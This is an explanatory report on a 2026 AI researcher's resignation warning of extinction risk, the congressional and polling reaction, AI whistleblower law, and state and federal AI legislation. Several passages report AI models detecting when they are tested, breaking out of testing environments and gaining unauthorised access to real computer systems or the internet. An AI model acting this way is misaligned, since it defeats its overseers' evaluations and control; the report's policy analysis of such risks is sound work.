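Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher, had spent three years at OpenAI and then Anthropic working on pretraining, the first and largest stage of building a model. On 8 September 2026 he announced on X that he was leaving the industry. He wrote that the two companies were "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives". He said that AI developers sincerely think their technology could "kill us all by the end of the decade". He added that many executives and senior researchers choose sensible-sounding words for the press, but that he had heard the same people express fear privately. Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026) quotes the passage at length.

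Coxon's main worry was recursive self-improvement, according to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic researcher's resignation sparks broad AI safety discussion*. The Next Web's *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* reports that he thought the companies' safety work was inadequate to the pressure they were under, though he did not call it fake. Researchers could see the hazards but carried on because they believed a competitor would move faster if they stopped.

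The next day he told Axios that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to outlast its competitors, but that he expected the race to make companies "cut corners" later (*Anthropic whistleblower gave up his equity to leave the company*). He also said it was "just a daily fact of working with these AIs" that models detect when researchers are testing them.

Coxon left Anthropic after four months, two months before any of his equity there would have vested. He kept his equity in OpenAI, so he would probably lose money if governments slowed AI development. This makes it harder to argue that he spoke out for financial gain.

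Three Anthropic safety researchers publicly backed Coxon. Evan Hubinger, who leads the company's Alignment Science team, wrote that "we really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans" and put the chance above 10% within the next decade. He also said Anthropic still had no plan for keeping superintelligence under human control, according to Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026). Samuel Marks wrote that extinction could happen in the next few years, and Joe Benton called Coxon's account "broadly accurate".

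Hubinger wrote that Coxon was correct, but their claims covered different periods. Coxon's "end of the decade" is about four years away, while Hubinger's estimate was for the next ten years. Someone could accept Hubinger's figure and still think that almost all of the danger comes after 2030. Many readers probably missed this difference and remembered a 10% chance of dying by 2030.

Coxon's post had more than 100 million views within days and over 150 million by the afternoon of 10 September. Jan Leike's resignation post in May 2024, which complained that safety at OpenAI had "taken a backseat to shiny products", had 6.1 million views, and Sharma's letter had about one million in its first two days. Fortune (2026) wrote that Coxon's posts reached more than 100 million people overnight, but X counts views, and one person can view a post several times. Coxon's audience was still many times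 larger than Leike's, and television and newspapers enlarged it further. The Daily Wire (2026) listed coverage in *Variety*, *TIME* and NBC News, and an interview on Fox News.

### A week in Washington

*Congress gripped by AI panic after doomsday warnings* (Solender, 2026) reports that dozens of members of Congress, mostly Democrats, called for urgent action within three days. Anna Paulina Luna, a Florida Republican, wanted a special session. Senator Bernie Sanders said that he and Representative Greg Casar would soon introduce a bill to pause advanced AI and ban superintelligence. Senator Ted Cruz, a Texas Republican, called the risk "scary as hell". In Britain, a former Treasury minister called for an international treaty on superintelligence.

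Most of the detailed proposals were older than the post:

- Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran, a Democrat and a Republican, already had a bill to require a human-operated "kill switch" in AI systems.
- Hawley and Richard Blumenthal had introduced theirs in 2025. It would have the Energy Department test advanced AI for dangers such as loss of control.
- Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan had a broader bill that would make large developers publish their safety frameworks. It would also block state laws on AI development for three years, which made it unpopular with some safety advocates and Democrats.

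Kingdon's theory predicts this scramble to attach existing solutions to a new problem. But a week after the post, Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026) reported that no bill had enough support. The people who controlled the timetable also did not want one.

President Trump replied on 14 September in a post that Solender links to, calling the idea of AI "taking over the World, destroying Humanity" a hoax. He asked when the leaders of an industry had ever called for regulation that would bankrupt them. He meant this to raise suspicion, though people usually find a statement more believable when it goes against the speaker's interests. In another post that day, he wrote that the only guardrail AI needs is a "STRONG AND SMART (High IQ!) PRESIDENT".

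Mike Johnson, the Speaker of the House, thought the warnings were overstated. "They can self-police, they can self-regulate," he said of the companies. He argued that America would lose its lead over China if it adopted a moratorium. Senator Thom Tillis, a retiring Republican, disagreed with Trump and rejected the word "hoax", though he still wanted regulation to begin with the industry. Several senators told Roll Call that their Republican colleagues had not discussed AI regulation in depth at their weekly policy lunch, seven days after the post.

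The House had four working days left before a six-week recess that would last until after the election. Johnson scheduled a narrow bill on data centres and nothing on frontier AI. Many Democrats were already talking about what they would do in 2027 if they won.

The warning quickly got Congress's attention and revived several bills. None got a vote, because the few leaders who decide which bills reach the floor were unconvinced.

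### Did public opinion change?

A few pollsters asked the same question before and after Coxon's post:

| Question | Before 8 September | After | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI is having a negative impact on society (Reuters/Ipsos) | 36% in August | 39% on 17–20 September | +3 |
| AI will do more harm than good in daily life (Quinnipiac) | 55% in March | 53% in September | −2 |
| AI is among the top five priorities for the president and Congress (Navigator) | 11% in August | 21% in October | +10 |

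The Reuters/Ipsos comparison has the shortest time between polls, so fewer other events could have affected it. But the September poll had only 1,277 respondents, according to *Americans grow wary as AI anxiety hits new high* (2026), so the three-point rise could easily be due to chance. The change in the Quinnipiac poll was also small, and in the opposite direction.

The increase Navigator found is too large to be due to chance, and it was much faster than the rise earlier in the year. This suggests that the autumn's news did more to raise AI's salience than to change minds about whether AI is harmful, since many people had already decided. But those two months also included an election campaign and further news about AI models, so not all ten points can be attributed to Coxon's post.

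AI was also becoming more important to voters well before September. In January 2026, Blue Rose Research (2026) found that AI ranked only 29th of 39 issues in importance but had gained more than any other over the previous year.

Comparing polls that asked different questions can make public opinion appear to shift much more. In a survey that ended on 3 June, 27% of registered voters thought it likely that humanity would go extinct because of AI, according to Jain (2026), in *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*. Eight days after Coxon's post, Common Dreams published *Poll Shows 63% of Americans Fear AI Could End Humanity* (2026). The first figure counts voters who thought extinction was *likely*, while the second counts people who feared that it *could* happen, so the two don't show that fear of extinction more than doubled over the summer. Many voters who called extinction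 likely in June might also have said they feared it could happen, had anyone asked.

Jain's survey also shows that a belief in extinction can have little effect on political priorities. Only 6% of voters named AI as one of their two top issues. A quarter of all voters thought extinction was likely but left AI out of their top two, and they made up more than nine in ten of those who expected extinction. They may have thought that politicians could do nothing about it, or not taken the question very seriously.

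It is even less clear whether Trump's reply changed anyone's mind. In a YouGov poll from 18 to 21 September, 45% of independents called AI's risks very serious, closer to the share of Democrats than of Republicans. Without results from the same question in early September, nobody can tell whether Trump made Republicans less worried by calling the danger a hoax or whether they were already less worried.

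A better way to measure the effect of a sudden event is to compare survey answers given just before it with answers given just after. Suppose a pollster was interviewing people from 6 to 11 September. Those who answered on the first two days could not have read Coxon's post, and those who answered on the last two had probably heard of it. If the two groups were otherwise alike, the difference between their answers would be a good estimate of the effect of that week's news. Jordi Muñoz and colleagues described the strengths and pitfalls of this method in a 2020 article in *Political Analysis*. One pitfall is that people who answer quickly may differ from people who need several reminders. American pollsters were publishing so many AI surveys that autumn that one of them may well have the necessary data.

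### Why this warning and not the others

Coxon's argument was not new, so his timing, his wording or luck must explain much of the reaction.

Over the summer, OpenAI and Anthropic had each announced that their models had broken out of testing environments and gained unauthorised access to real computer systems, according to PBS News. Hawley and Blumenthal cited such incidents as their reason for demanding a vote, writing to congressional leaders that rogue AI agents had "removed lingering doubts" about the damage these systems could do. They might have sent much the same letter if Coxon had kept his job, but the post probably affected when they sent it and how many people noticed.

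Lichtenberg emphasises hostility to data centres. Polls by Gallup and others found that a majority became hostile to them in February and March 2026, and by September at least 71% of people opposed having one built nearby. Local opposition blocked or delayed at least 75 projects, worth about $130 billion, in the first three months of the year. Voters who were already angry with AI companies may have been more willing to believe damaging claims about them.

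This probably helps explain why Coxon reached more people than Leike did in 2024, when few Americans had an opinion about data centres. It explains Sharma's small audience much less well, because his letter appeared just as opinion was turning. It also cannot explain why the reaction began on 8 September and not a month earlier. Hostility to data centres had a more visible influence on Congress's agenda, since the only AI-related bill Johnson scheduled was about data centres.

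The approaching election gave candidates a reason to sound concerned and Democrats a reason to blame Republicans for inaction. Representative Joe Morelle, a New York Democrat, said Republicans "should be ashamed". But the election also kept lawmakers away from the Capitol for six weeks. If Coxon had resigned in February, fewer politicians might have commented, but Congress would have had months to pass legislation.

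An availability cascade, in which repetition makes a danger seem more likely, could explain the size of the audience without any of these causes. A small early advantage can grow very large online. If a few popular accounts share one post and not another, the first may reach 100 times as many people even though both make the same argument. Lichtenberg points out that a receptive public makes a cascade easier to start, so a cascade and the other causes can both contribute.

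The content of the post probably mattered as well. Coxon named two companies and a date, while Sharma wrote about interconnected crises. Most importantly, Hubinger, a senior Anthropic researcher, agreed with Coxon within hours. His reply made it difficult to dismiss Coxon as a disgruntled former employee, and readers learned that someone still in charge of safety work thought there was no plan. It also gave journalists a second story. No colleague of similar rank is known to have backed Sharma in this way.

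### What the companies changed

Two of the seven disclosures led an AI company to reverse a specific policy. OpenAI withdrew its exit terms after Vox's stories, and Meta deleted its rules on romantic chats with children after Reuters asked about them. Both companies changed exactly what had been disclosed, did so within days, and acknowledged the connection.

On 20 September 2026, 12 days after Coxon's post, OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its most capable models until 1 October. Despite the timing, *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026), OpenAI's own account, attributes the pause to a research model having gained limited internet access, which would be a reason to pause even if no one had resigned.

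OpenAI's explanation may be incomplete, and the company might have responded less cautiously if so many members of Congress had not been talking about AI. However, PBS News reports that OpenAI and Anthropic had already paused some evaluations over the summer, before Coxon spoke, so OpenAI evidently did not need a viral resignation to make it pause.

Nine days after Coxon's post, PBS News' *As AI behavior raises concerns, ex-researcher Jacob Coxon warns* (2026) reported that OpenAI had decided to reveal six more cases of "concerning or unexpected" model behaviour. OpenAI's reasons are harder to judge. It may have planned the announcement for weeks, or it may have wanted to publish before another employee did. Internal emails could show why, but nobody outside the company has seen any.

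### Leaked documents and personal warnings

| Disclosure | Evidence | First visible result | Time taken |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's exit agreements | Leaked contracts | OpenAI dropped the terms | Under a week |
| "Right to Warn" letter | Signatories' judgement | A bill to protect insiders | About 11 months |
| Complaint to the SEC | Descriptions of contracts | None known | – |
| Meta's chatbot rules | Leaked rulebook | Meta deleted the passages | Before publication |
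| February resignations | Personal accounts | None known | – |
| July letter | Signatories' judgement | None known | – |
| Coxon's resignation | Personal account, backed by colleagues | Calls for action in Congress | Under three days |

Leaked documents look more effective than resignation letters in this table. Anyone can check a document, and a company that admits it is genuine then has to defend or change it. Readers of a resignation letter mostly have to trust the writer, and a spokesperson can reply that the company takes safety very seriously, which no outsider can easily disprove.

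But the documents also exposed much smaller problems than the one Coxon raised. OpenAI could cancel a contract clause and Meta could delete a paragraph quickly and at almost no cost. Coxon wanted companies to stop racing to build the product on which they had staked their future. Even if he had leaked 200 pages along with his post, the companies would still have had strong reasons to refuse. Frances Haugen's documents concerned something closer to Facebook's core business, and Congress has still not passed a law in response.

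The table has too few cases to separate the effect of the evidence from the effect of how much the insider asked for. A fair comparison would need a personal warning about something a company could easily fix, or leaked documents about a catastrophic danger. Hitzig's essay comes close to being such a warning, because she objected to a particular advertising strategy, but none of the seven disclosures included leaked documents about a catastrophic danger.

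Warnings can also reveal what documents may not record, such as researchers' private fears about their own work. Coxon's warning made it easier for colleagues to speak, and three did so almost immediately. Forlini (2026), in *An ex-Anthropic researcher claims AI could kill us all by 2030*, suggests that because Coxon offered so little detail, others may feel less pressure to produce proof before they speak.

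### The case against the warnings

Forlini nevertheless thinks Coxon's post was more likely to create anxiety than change. Coxon didn't name a project that a regulator could stop or an executive who had ignored a danger, and he didn't propose a law. The journalist Taylor Lorenz accused him of "vagueposting and fomenting fear", which she expected to lead to terrible policy. Ian Krietzberg, who covers AI for Puck News, said Coxon was not blowing the whistle, because he revealed no private information about the companies' practices.

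Krietzberg is right that Coxon and Hubinger disclosed no wrongdoing, but in the ordinary sense a whistleblower can also disclose a danger. They told the public what a company's staff fear and that its safety researchers lack a plan. How much of this was news is debatable, because prominent researchers had been giving similar estimates for years. The criticism about remedies is stronger, because a legislator who believed the whole post would still not have known what to vote for.

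Some critics suspected that the warnings were marketing. Anthropic was weeks away from going public at a valuation of perhaps $2 trillion, and describing its products as powerful enough to end the world could make them seem valuable. Axios reported that many people read Hubinger's reply as either calculated fear marketing or a terrible blunder. Marketing is an unlikely motive for Coxon, who had given up his Anthropic shares. It is a possible motive for Hubinger, but saying that the company has no plan to control its future products would be unlikely to reassure investors.

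Insiders have also been wrong before. In *Anthropic Just Threatened to Kill Billions of People. This Is Not Okay*, Newport recalls hearing in 2023 about a former OpenAI engineer who was certain that the company was months away from runaway self-improvement. People who work at an AI lab learn early what its models can do, but they gain much less insight into how the world will respond over ten years. People who believe AI is extremely dangerous may also be more likely to take jobs in AI safety.

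Katja Grace and colleagues surveyed 2,778 published AI researchers for *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024). Depending on how the question was worded, between 38% and 51% of respondents gave at least a 10% chance to human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of control. Hubinger's estimate is therefore fairly common among researchers, though many others put the risk much lower. All of these figures are personal judgements, so they show that the worry is widespread but don't measure the risk itself.

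*From Catastrophic to Concrete* (2025) makes a practical objection that even people who share Coxon's fears might accept: talking to the public about extinction is a poor way to build a movement, since years of prominent warnings had produced little sign of one. The reaction in September shows that an extinction warning can attract enormous attention under the right conditions, but it is less clear that the warning built a movement. The public may also still care more about nearer harms. Quinnipiac found that month that 52% of Americans were more concerned about people using AI to do harm, and 33% about AI agents doing harm on their own.

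Extreme predictions can also reduce a speaker's influence with lawmakers. A senior Democrat on a House committee told Solender anonymously, "I think he's wrong", and said that people who make such predictions usually undermine their own credibility. The lawmaker still supported creating a select committee on AI, partly because its members could learn about the subject.

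## Laws that protect people who report dangers at AI companies

Most American whistleblower laws mainly protect people who report crimes and other violations. Jacob Coxon did not accuse Anthropic or OpenAI of breaking the law, so most of these laws would not have helped him if he had taken the same warning to a regulator while he still worked at Anthropic and the company had fired him for it.

### Dangers that break no law

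No general federal law protects private-sector workers who report wrongdoing. *How to design AI whistleblower legislation*, a guide from the legal research institute LawAI, describes a patchwork of state laws, court decisions, and federal statutes for particular industries, such as railways and food processing. Section 1102.5 of California's Labor Code is the most important of these for AI because most frontier developers have their headquarters in the state. It protects employees who report a violation of any federal, state or local law to the government or to someone with authority inside the company.

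LawAI imagines a company whose tests show that a new model, with a little coaxing, is very good at helping people make biological weapons. The company releases it anyway, and a tester alerts the government. Section 1102.5 does not protect the tester unless the release broke some law. A few laws are broader. Federal law protects federal employees who report a "substantial and specific danger" to public health or safety, and New York and Illinois give private-sector workers similar protection.

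Contracts leave whistleblowers even less protected. Technology companies routinely ask staff to sign nondisclosure agreements, which forbid them to share confidential information outside the company. Courts sometimes refuse to enforce these agreements against whistleblowers, but an engineer cannot know in advance whether a court will refuse, so even an unenforceable agreement can keep her quiet. Whistleblowers also face risks under trade secret law. Since 2016 a federal statute has given immunity to people who disclose a trade secret in confidence to an official or a lawyer, but only if they are reporting a suspected violation of law.

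### Two laws in force and two proposals

| | California's SB 53 | EU Whistleblower Directive | AI Whistleblower Protection Act (S. 1792) | Great American AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who can report | Employees responsible for managing the risk of critical safety incidents | Employees, contractors, suppliers and others with a work connection | Current and former employees and contractors | As in S. 1792 |
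| What | Catastrophic risks and violations of SB 53 | Breaches of the AI Act | Violations of federal law, security lapses, and failure to respond properly to a serious danger | Violations of federal law, and perhaps some dangers |
| To whom | State Attorney General, federal authorities, managers, some colleagues | The employer, national authorities, the EU's AI Office; the public in limited cases | Regulators, law enforcement, Congress, managers | As in S. 1792 |
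| Belief required | Reasonable cause to believe | Reasonable grounds to believe | Reasonable belief | Reasonable belief |
| Remedy for retaliation | Damages, court orders, legal fees | Varies by country | Reinstatement, double back pay, damages | As in S. 1792 |
| Nondisclosure agreements | Cannot block a protected report | No liability for a report needed to reveal a breach | Cannot waive the whistleblower's rights | As in S. 1792 |
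| Status | In force since January 2026 | Covers the AI Act since August 2026 | Not passed | Discussion draft |

SB 53, California's law on frontier developers, sets a high bar for reporting a danger that breaks no law. It defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to over $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. The model must also do so by giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, by committing a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or by escaping control. LawAI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* points out that a cyberattack directed by a human would not count, however large. Hundreds of deaths in separate incidents would not count either.

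The law protects people who report broken promises more broadly. A large frontier developer now violates SB 53 if it ignores its own published safety framework or misleads the public about whether it is following it. Section 1102.5 protects any employee who reports such a violation, including one whose job has nothing to do with safety. It does not protect contractors, although AI companies often hire them to test models. An earlier version of SB 53 covered contractors, but legislators removed that protection, according to an analysis by the California State Assembly.

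It is also unclear how many companies the law covers. SB 53 defines a frontier developer as one that has used more than 10²⁶ computing operations to train a model. In January 2026, LawAI knew of only two companies that had publicly passed this threshold, OpenAI and xAI, though others may have done so without announcing it. California's Department of Technology must recommend each year, starting by January 2027, whether to update the definition.

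The EU's 2019 Whistleblower Directive has covered violations of the AI Act since 2 August 2026, though some member states may be slow to apply it, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu, a guide to the Act. On the same day, the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises general-purpose models, gained formal powers of investigation and enforcement. It has said it prefers to start with "technical compliance dialogues" with companies, according to Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026).

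The AI Office also runs an online reporting tool for people with a professional connection to the companies the office supervises (European Commission's *AI Act Whistleblower Tool*). The office's deadlines are seven working days to acknowledge a report, fourteen to decide whether it can handle the case, and three months, or six in exceptional cases, to describe any follow-up (eucrim's *Commission Launches AI Act Whistleblower Tool*).

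Neither American proposal has passed. S. 1792 went to a Senate committee in May 2025, and BillTrack50, which tracks legislation, showed no further action a year later. In June 2026, two sponsors of S. 1792 offered nearly identical language as an amendment to the annual defence bill, according to Sayidali, Ganz and Koch's *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (2026). Senate Democrats blocked the defence bill in July over objections to the war with Iran (CBS News' *Senate Democrats block must-pass defense policy bill over Iran war objections* (2026)). The defence bill was still pending in November.

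Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan released the Great American AI Act in June 2026 as a 269-page draft for comment (Ripon Advance's *Obernolte unveils bipartisan AI framework* (2026)). In July they introduced a narrower bill drawn from it, the FRONTIER Act. Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026) lists audits and incident reports among the bill's main provisions but not whistleblower protection, so the bill may omit that part of the draft.

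### An engineer with a nondisclosure agreement

Suppose an engineer in San Francisco believes that her company's next model could help a novice make a biological weapon. She writes a memo to her managers, who discuss it and decide to release the model anyway. The company has broken no law. She wants to tell a government official, but she has signed an agreement not to discuss the company's models with outsiders.

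Under SB 53, whether an employee is protected depends on her job. If she tests models for dangerous abilities, the law very probably covers her, so she can go to the Attorney General and the company cannot use an agreement to stop her. If she writes training code, a court might have to decide. LawAI thinks the law's definition of a covered employee could include everyone who works on information security, or only a few members of the safety team. The law also protects reports about only certain kinds of danger. For example, it would not protect her report if she feared that the model would help terrorists with conventional explosives.

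An engineer in Munich with a German contract would be in a different position because the Directive protects people who report breaches of EU rules. The AI Act requires companies with the most powerful general-purpose models to assess and reduce serious risks, so releasing the model despite her memo might be a breach. The Directive also covers conduct that defeats the purpose of EU rules, and she needs only reasonable grounds to believe that the release falls into either category. If she meets these conditions, she is not liable for breaking her nondisclosure agreement.

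The San Francisco engineer could use the AI Office's tool too. It accepts reports of violations of the Act and of other activities that could endanger health or public trust, according to AIWI, a nonprofit that supports AI whistleblowers. But the EU's protection against retaliation applies to people whose contracts are under EU law. The AI Office would keep her name confidential, but if her employer worked out that she had made the report, the Directive would not protect her from being fired.

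The *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (S. 1792; U.S. Congress, 2025) fits her case best because it was written for dangers that break no law. It covers any "failure to appropriately respond" to a substantial and specific danger. Gitau, Sayidali and colleagues (2026) support the bill in their paper *The AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, but want Congress to delete the quoted phrase. They argue that a whistleblower would have to show both that the danger existed and that the response was inadequate, and that the employer could point to any response, however cosmetic. In her case, the employer could point to the managers' discussion of the memo.

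This criticism is partly overstated. The bill protects anyone who "reasonably believes" that a failure has occurred, so she could be wrong on both points and still be protected. But she would have to persuade a judge that both beliefs were reasonable, and no court has interpreted the phrase.

U.S. Congress' *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (2026) would help her least. It copies much of S. 1792 but defines an "AI violation" as a violation of federal law and leaves out the clause on dangers. However, it refers to the statute that lets federal employees report substantial and specific dangers. A court might read this reference as giving her the same right, or might decide that a rule for civil servants does not apply to a private company.

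The draft would also block state laws about AI development for three years. California's general whistleblower statute would survive, but companies could argue that SB 53's protections would not. If they won, the engineer could have less protection than she has now.

None of the three American texts would protect someone who took her warning to a newspaper. The Directive would in limited cases, such as when officials have failed to act on her report or the public is in imminent danger. Gitau and colleagues want a similar exception in S. 1792, but two of them, Ganz and Koch, advise against one in *AI Whistleblowing Law* (2026), a guide published the same month, arguing that it would be unprecedented in the United States. American law therefore encourages people to warn officials rather than voters. A confidential report might change policy without any public outcry, but if officials ignore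 it, the public may never find out.

Officials who receive a report may be unable to act on it. LawAI notes that California's Attorney General has no clear mandate to intervene when nobody has broken the law, and that no federal authority has established jurisdiction over catastrophic AI risks. An engineer could therefore be fully protected for reporting a dangerous release to officials who have no power to stop it.

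### If the company retaliates

Companies seldom admit to firing someone for whistleblowing. Sayidali and colleagues describe a senior safety executive whom OpenAI fired in January 2026, within weeks after she objected to a product launch and raised concerns about children's safety. The company said her dismissal was unrelated and accused her of sexual discrimination against a male employee. She denies the accusation, and outsiders cannot tell who is right.

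SB 53 and both federal proposals deal with this uncertainty by shifting the burden of proof, which can decide who wins when the evidence is unclear. The employee first has to show that her report was probably a contributing factor in the company's decision. If she does, the company has to prove, by clear and convincing evidence, that it would have done the same thing without the report.

A whistleblower who wins her case may still not recover everything she lost. Ganz and Koch cite self-reported data that put median pay for Anthropic engineers at about $557,000 a year, roughly half of it in equity. S. 1792 would double her back pay but does not mention equity, and courts have not settled whether employees can recover unvested shares. Losing their jobs could also force engineers on work visas to leave the country before their cases are heard.

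Fines for retaliation are tiny compared with these companies' revenue. California can fine a company up to $10,000, slightly less than that median engineer earns in a week. That is 0.002% of a year's revenue for a company with $500 million in revenue, the minimum for a large frontier developer under SB 53. Gitau and colleagues propose fines of up to 1% of worldwide revenue, which would be $5 million for the same company.

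### Do whistleblower laws work?

The best-known evidence on who exposes corporate wrongdoing is "Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?" (2010), by the economists Alexander Dyck, Adair Morse and Luigi Zingales. They studied 216 alleged frauds at large American companies between 1996 and 2004. Employees exposed 17% of them, more than auditors (10%) or the Securities and Exchange Commission (7%).

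Exposing fraud often damaged these employees' careers. In 82% of the cases where their names became known, they said that they had been fired, had quit under pressure or had been given significantly different duties. Financial rewards seemed to encourage employees to come forward. People who expose fraud against the government can sue on its behalf and keep part of what it recovers. This is especially relevant in healthcare, where the government pays many of the bills. Employees exposed 41% of frauds in healthcare and 14% in other industries. Healthcare differs from other industries in many ways, so the reward may not explain the whole gap. None of the four AI regimes offers such a reward.

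Ganz and Koch give a more favorable figure, saying that whistleblower protections uncover 40% of fraud, compared with 16.5% for internal audits. The numbers closely match a 2016 survey by the Association of Certified Fraud Examiners, in which tips uncovered 39.1% of cases. But only about half of those tips came from employees; the rest came from customers, suppliers and others. Some people also report fraud whatever the law says, and the survey did not test how much would have been reported without legal protection.

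Jonas Heese and Gerardo Pérez-Cavazos (2021) came closer to testing whether fear of retaliation keeps people quiet. They found that workers filed more complaints about workplace safety when American states made unemployment benefits more generous, so that losing a job cost less. This suggests that a law would produce more reports if it actually reduced what people risk by speaking up.

Whistleblower laws may not protect employees in practice. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 protected employees of public companies who reported fraud, but the Labor Department dismissed more than 1,000 of the first 1,600 cases, according to two senators whom Gitau and colleagues cite. Some of those cases were no doubt weak, but many failed because the employee worked for a subsidiary rather than the listed company itself. Congress fixed this in 2010. SB 53's vague definition of a covered employee could cause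 a similar problem.

All this evidence concerns fraud or ordinary workplace hazards, where an investigator can usually check the accounts or inspect the equipment. An engineer who warns that a model might escape control next year is making a prediction, and officials may never learn whether she was right.

The first official figures on AI whistleblower reports will come from California. Starting in 2027, the state's Attorney General must publish anonymised information each year about the reports from covered employees that the office has reviewed. A low number will be hard to interpret, because it could mean that companies are safe, that employees are afraid to report or that they don't know the law exists. The figures will also leave out concerns that employees raised only with their managers.

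### Trade secrets and mistaken reports

Companies have a legitimate worry about trade secrets. LawAI points out that if a law protected every disclosure about frontier models, a company could hire a rival's engineer, obtain the rival's model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), and claim the disclosure was whistleblowing. Publishing the details of a dangerous ability could also help someone copy it. San Francisco Public Press' *California's New AI Safety Law Created the Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* reports that even some safety organisations, including a few that AI firms fund, think requiring too much transparency could put leading companies at a competitive disadvantage.

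These are good arguments against protecting every leak, but they are much weaker against protecting confidential reports to officials. SB 53 exempts employees' reports from California's public records law, and state officials must strongly consider trade secrets before passing a report on. The AI Office uses encryption and limits which of its staff can see reports. S. 1792 offers companies less reassurance because it lets an engineer report to any member of Congress, who could read the information aloud on the House or Senate floor.

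The bill also leaves the engineer at risk because it protects only "lawful" acts, and the 2016 immunity for disclosing trade secrets covers only suspected violations of law. If she gave officials technical details about a dangerous but legal model, her employer could argue that she had acted unlawfully and therefore lost her protection. Congress could prevent this by extending the immunity to reports of serious danger.

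Companies can also reasonably fear mistaken reports, since an engineer may see one alarming test result without knowing that another team has already fixed the problem. A law that requires a reasonable belief excludes wild guesses but deliberately protects honest mistakes, because few people would report a danger if they had to be certain of it. A mistaken confidential report also does a company far less damage than a mistaken post with 100 million views.

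False alarms are worth tolerating if they cost less than the harm that accurate reports prevent. Suppose officials receive 100 reports and spend $50,000 investigating each, or $5 million in total. If 99 are mistaken, but acting on the other one reduces the chance of a $1 billion accident by one percentage point, the expected saving is $10 million. These numbers are invented, and they leave out the cost to a company that delays a safe product while officials investigate. But $1 billion is the smallest property loss that SB 53 counts as catastrophic, and the accidents that worry Coxon would be far worse.

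## What voters and legislatures did about AI in 2025 and 2026

Legislators and voters made several decisions about AI between 2024 and the end of 2026. In each case, officials may have followed public opinion, given way to lobbyists, or done what suited their party. A decision is firmer evidence than a poll answer because it has consequences, but there is rarely a reliable account of why people voted as they did.

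### California's two attempts

In August 2024 California's legislature passed SB 1047, which would have made developers of the largest models responsible for preventing catastrophes. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on 29 September. Exactly a year later he signed SB 53, a much narrower bill by the same state senator, Scott Wiener.

| | SB 1047 (vetoed) | SB 53 (signed) |
|---|---|---|
| Main duty | Take reasonable care to prevent catastrophic harm | Publish a safety framework and follow it |
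| Emergency shutdown | Developers must be able to shut a model down | No requirement |
| Outside audits | Every year | No requirement |
| Reporting a safety incident | Within 72 hours | Within 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger |
| Maximum fine | 10% of the cost of the computing power used for training, or 30% for repeat violations | $1 million per violation |

The maximum fine for a first violation under SB 1047 would have been $10 million for a model trained with $100 million of computing power, ten times the maximum under SB 53.

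In his veto message, Newsom objected that SB 1047 singled out large, expensive models when smaller ones might be just as dangerous. This can't fully explain why he signed SB 53, which also covers only models above a size threshold. The more important difference is that Wiener had dropped the duty of care, the audits and the shutdown requirement. OpenAI, Meta and Google had all opposed SB 1047, as had eight California Democrats in Congress. Anthropic endorsed SB 53, and most other large developers objected much less loudly. Newsom also had backing from a group of academics he had asked for advice after the veto. In June 2025 they recommended transparency, incident reporting and whistleblower protection, which became the core of SB 53.

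Public opinion explains little of the change. Support for SB 1047 in 2024 ranged from 28% to 59% depending on who wrote the question, and there is no sign that Californians wanted weaker rules a year later. The companies' objections are a much better guide to which provisions survived. But lobbying did not get the industry everything it wanted, since many firms would have preferred no state law. Wiener could return to the subject within months of the veto partly because many voters and legislators still wanted something done.

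### Three attempts to block state laws

In May 2025, House Republicans put a ten-year ban on enforcing state AI laws into President Trump's budget bill. The House passed the bill 215 to 214. Marjorie Taylor Greene, a Georgia Republican who had voted for it, later said she had not known the ban was there.

On 1 July the Senate voted 99 to 1 to take the ban out, but the outcome had been uncertain until shortly before the vote. Two days earlier Ted Cruz, the ban's main champion in the Senate, had agreed on a five-year version with Marsha Blackburn of Tennessee, one of its leading Republican critics. Blackburn abandoned the deal the next day and proposed the amendment that removed the ban. Even Cruz voted for removal once the ban was clearly going to fail, and the margin was so wide mostly because senators had nothing to gain from defending a losing position on the record.

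Few voters had heard of the ban, so organised opposition explains its defeat better than general public demand does. Forty state attorneys general and 17 Republican governors had written to Congress opposing it, and children's safety groups and musicians also campaigned against it. The governors and attorneys general were defending their own powers as well as their voters. The sequence also fits Culpepper's theory of quiet politics, since the ban got through the House when hardly anyone was paying attention and failed after people noticed it.

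Republican leaders tried again in December 2025 with the annual defence bill, and failed. Trump then signed his executive order against state AI laws. Soon afterwards, *How U.S. Voters Feel About AI Accelerationism* (Toscano and Stone, 2026) reported a survey of almost 6,200 Americans, many of them in five Republican states and Michigan. In the survey, 62% of voters thought states should be free to regulate the use of AI in businesses and at home.

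In an experiment within the survey, each respondent considered a Democratic or Republican candidate who held one of three randomly assigned positions: making AI companies liable for harm to children, limiting state AI laws, or speeding up permits for power plants to supply data centres. Supporting liability made candidates of both parties more popular. Republican voters nationally were fairly neutral about limiting state laws, but those in Michigan and Louisiana were strongly against it. The Institute for Family Studies, which published the survey, opposes such limits. Toscano and Stone also advise readers to be skeptical of what people say about switching their votes. Because the positions were randomly assigned, the experiment shows that a candidate's position on AI changes what voters tell a pollster, but it doesn't show that it changes how they vote.

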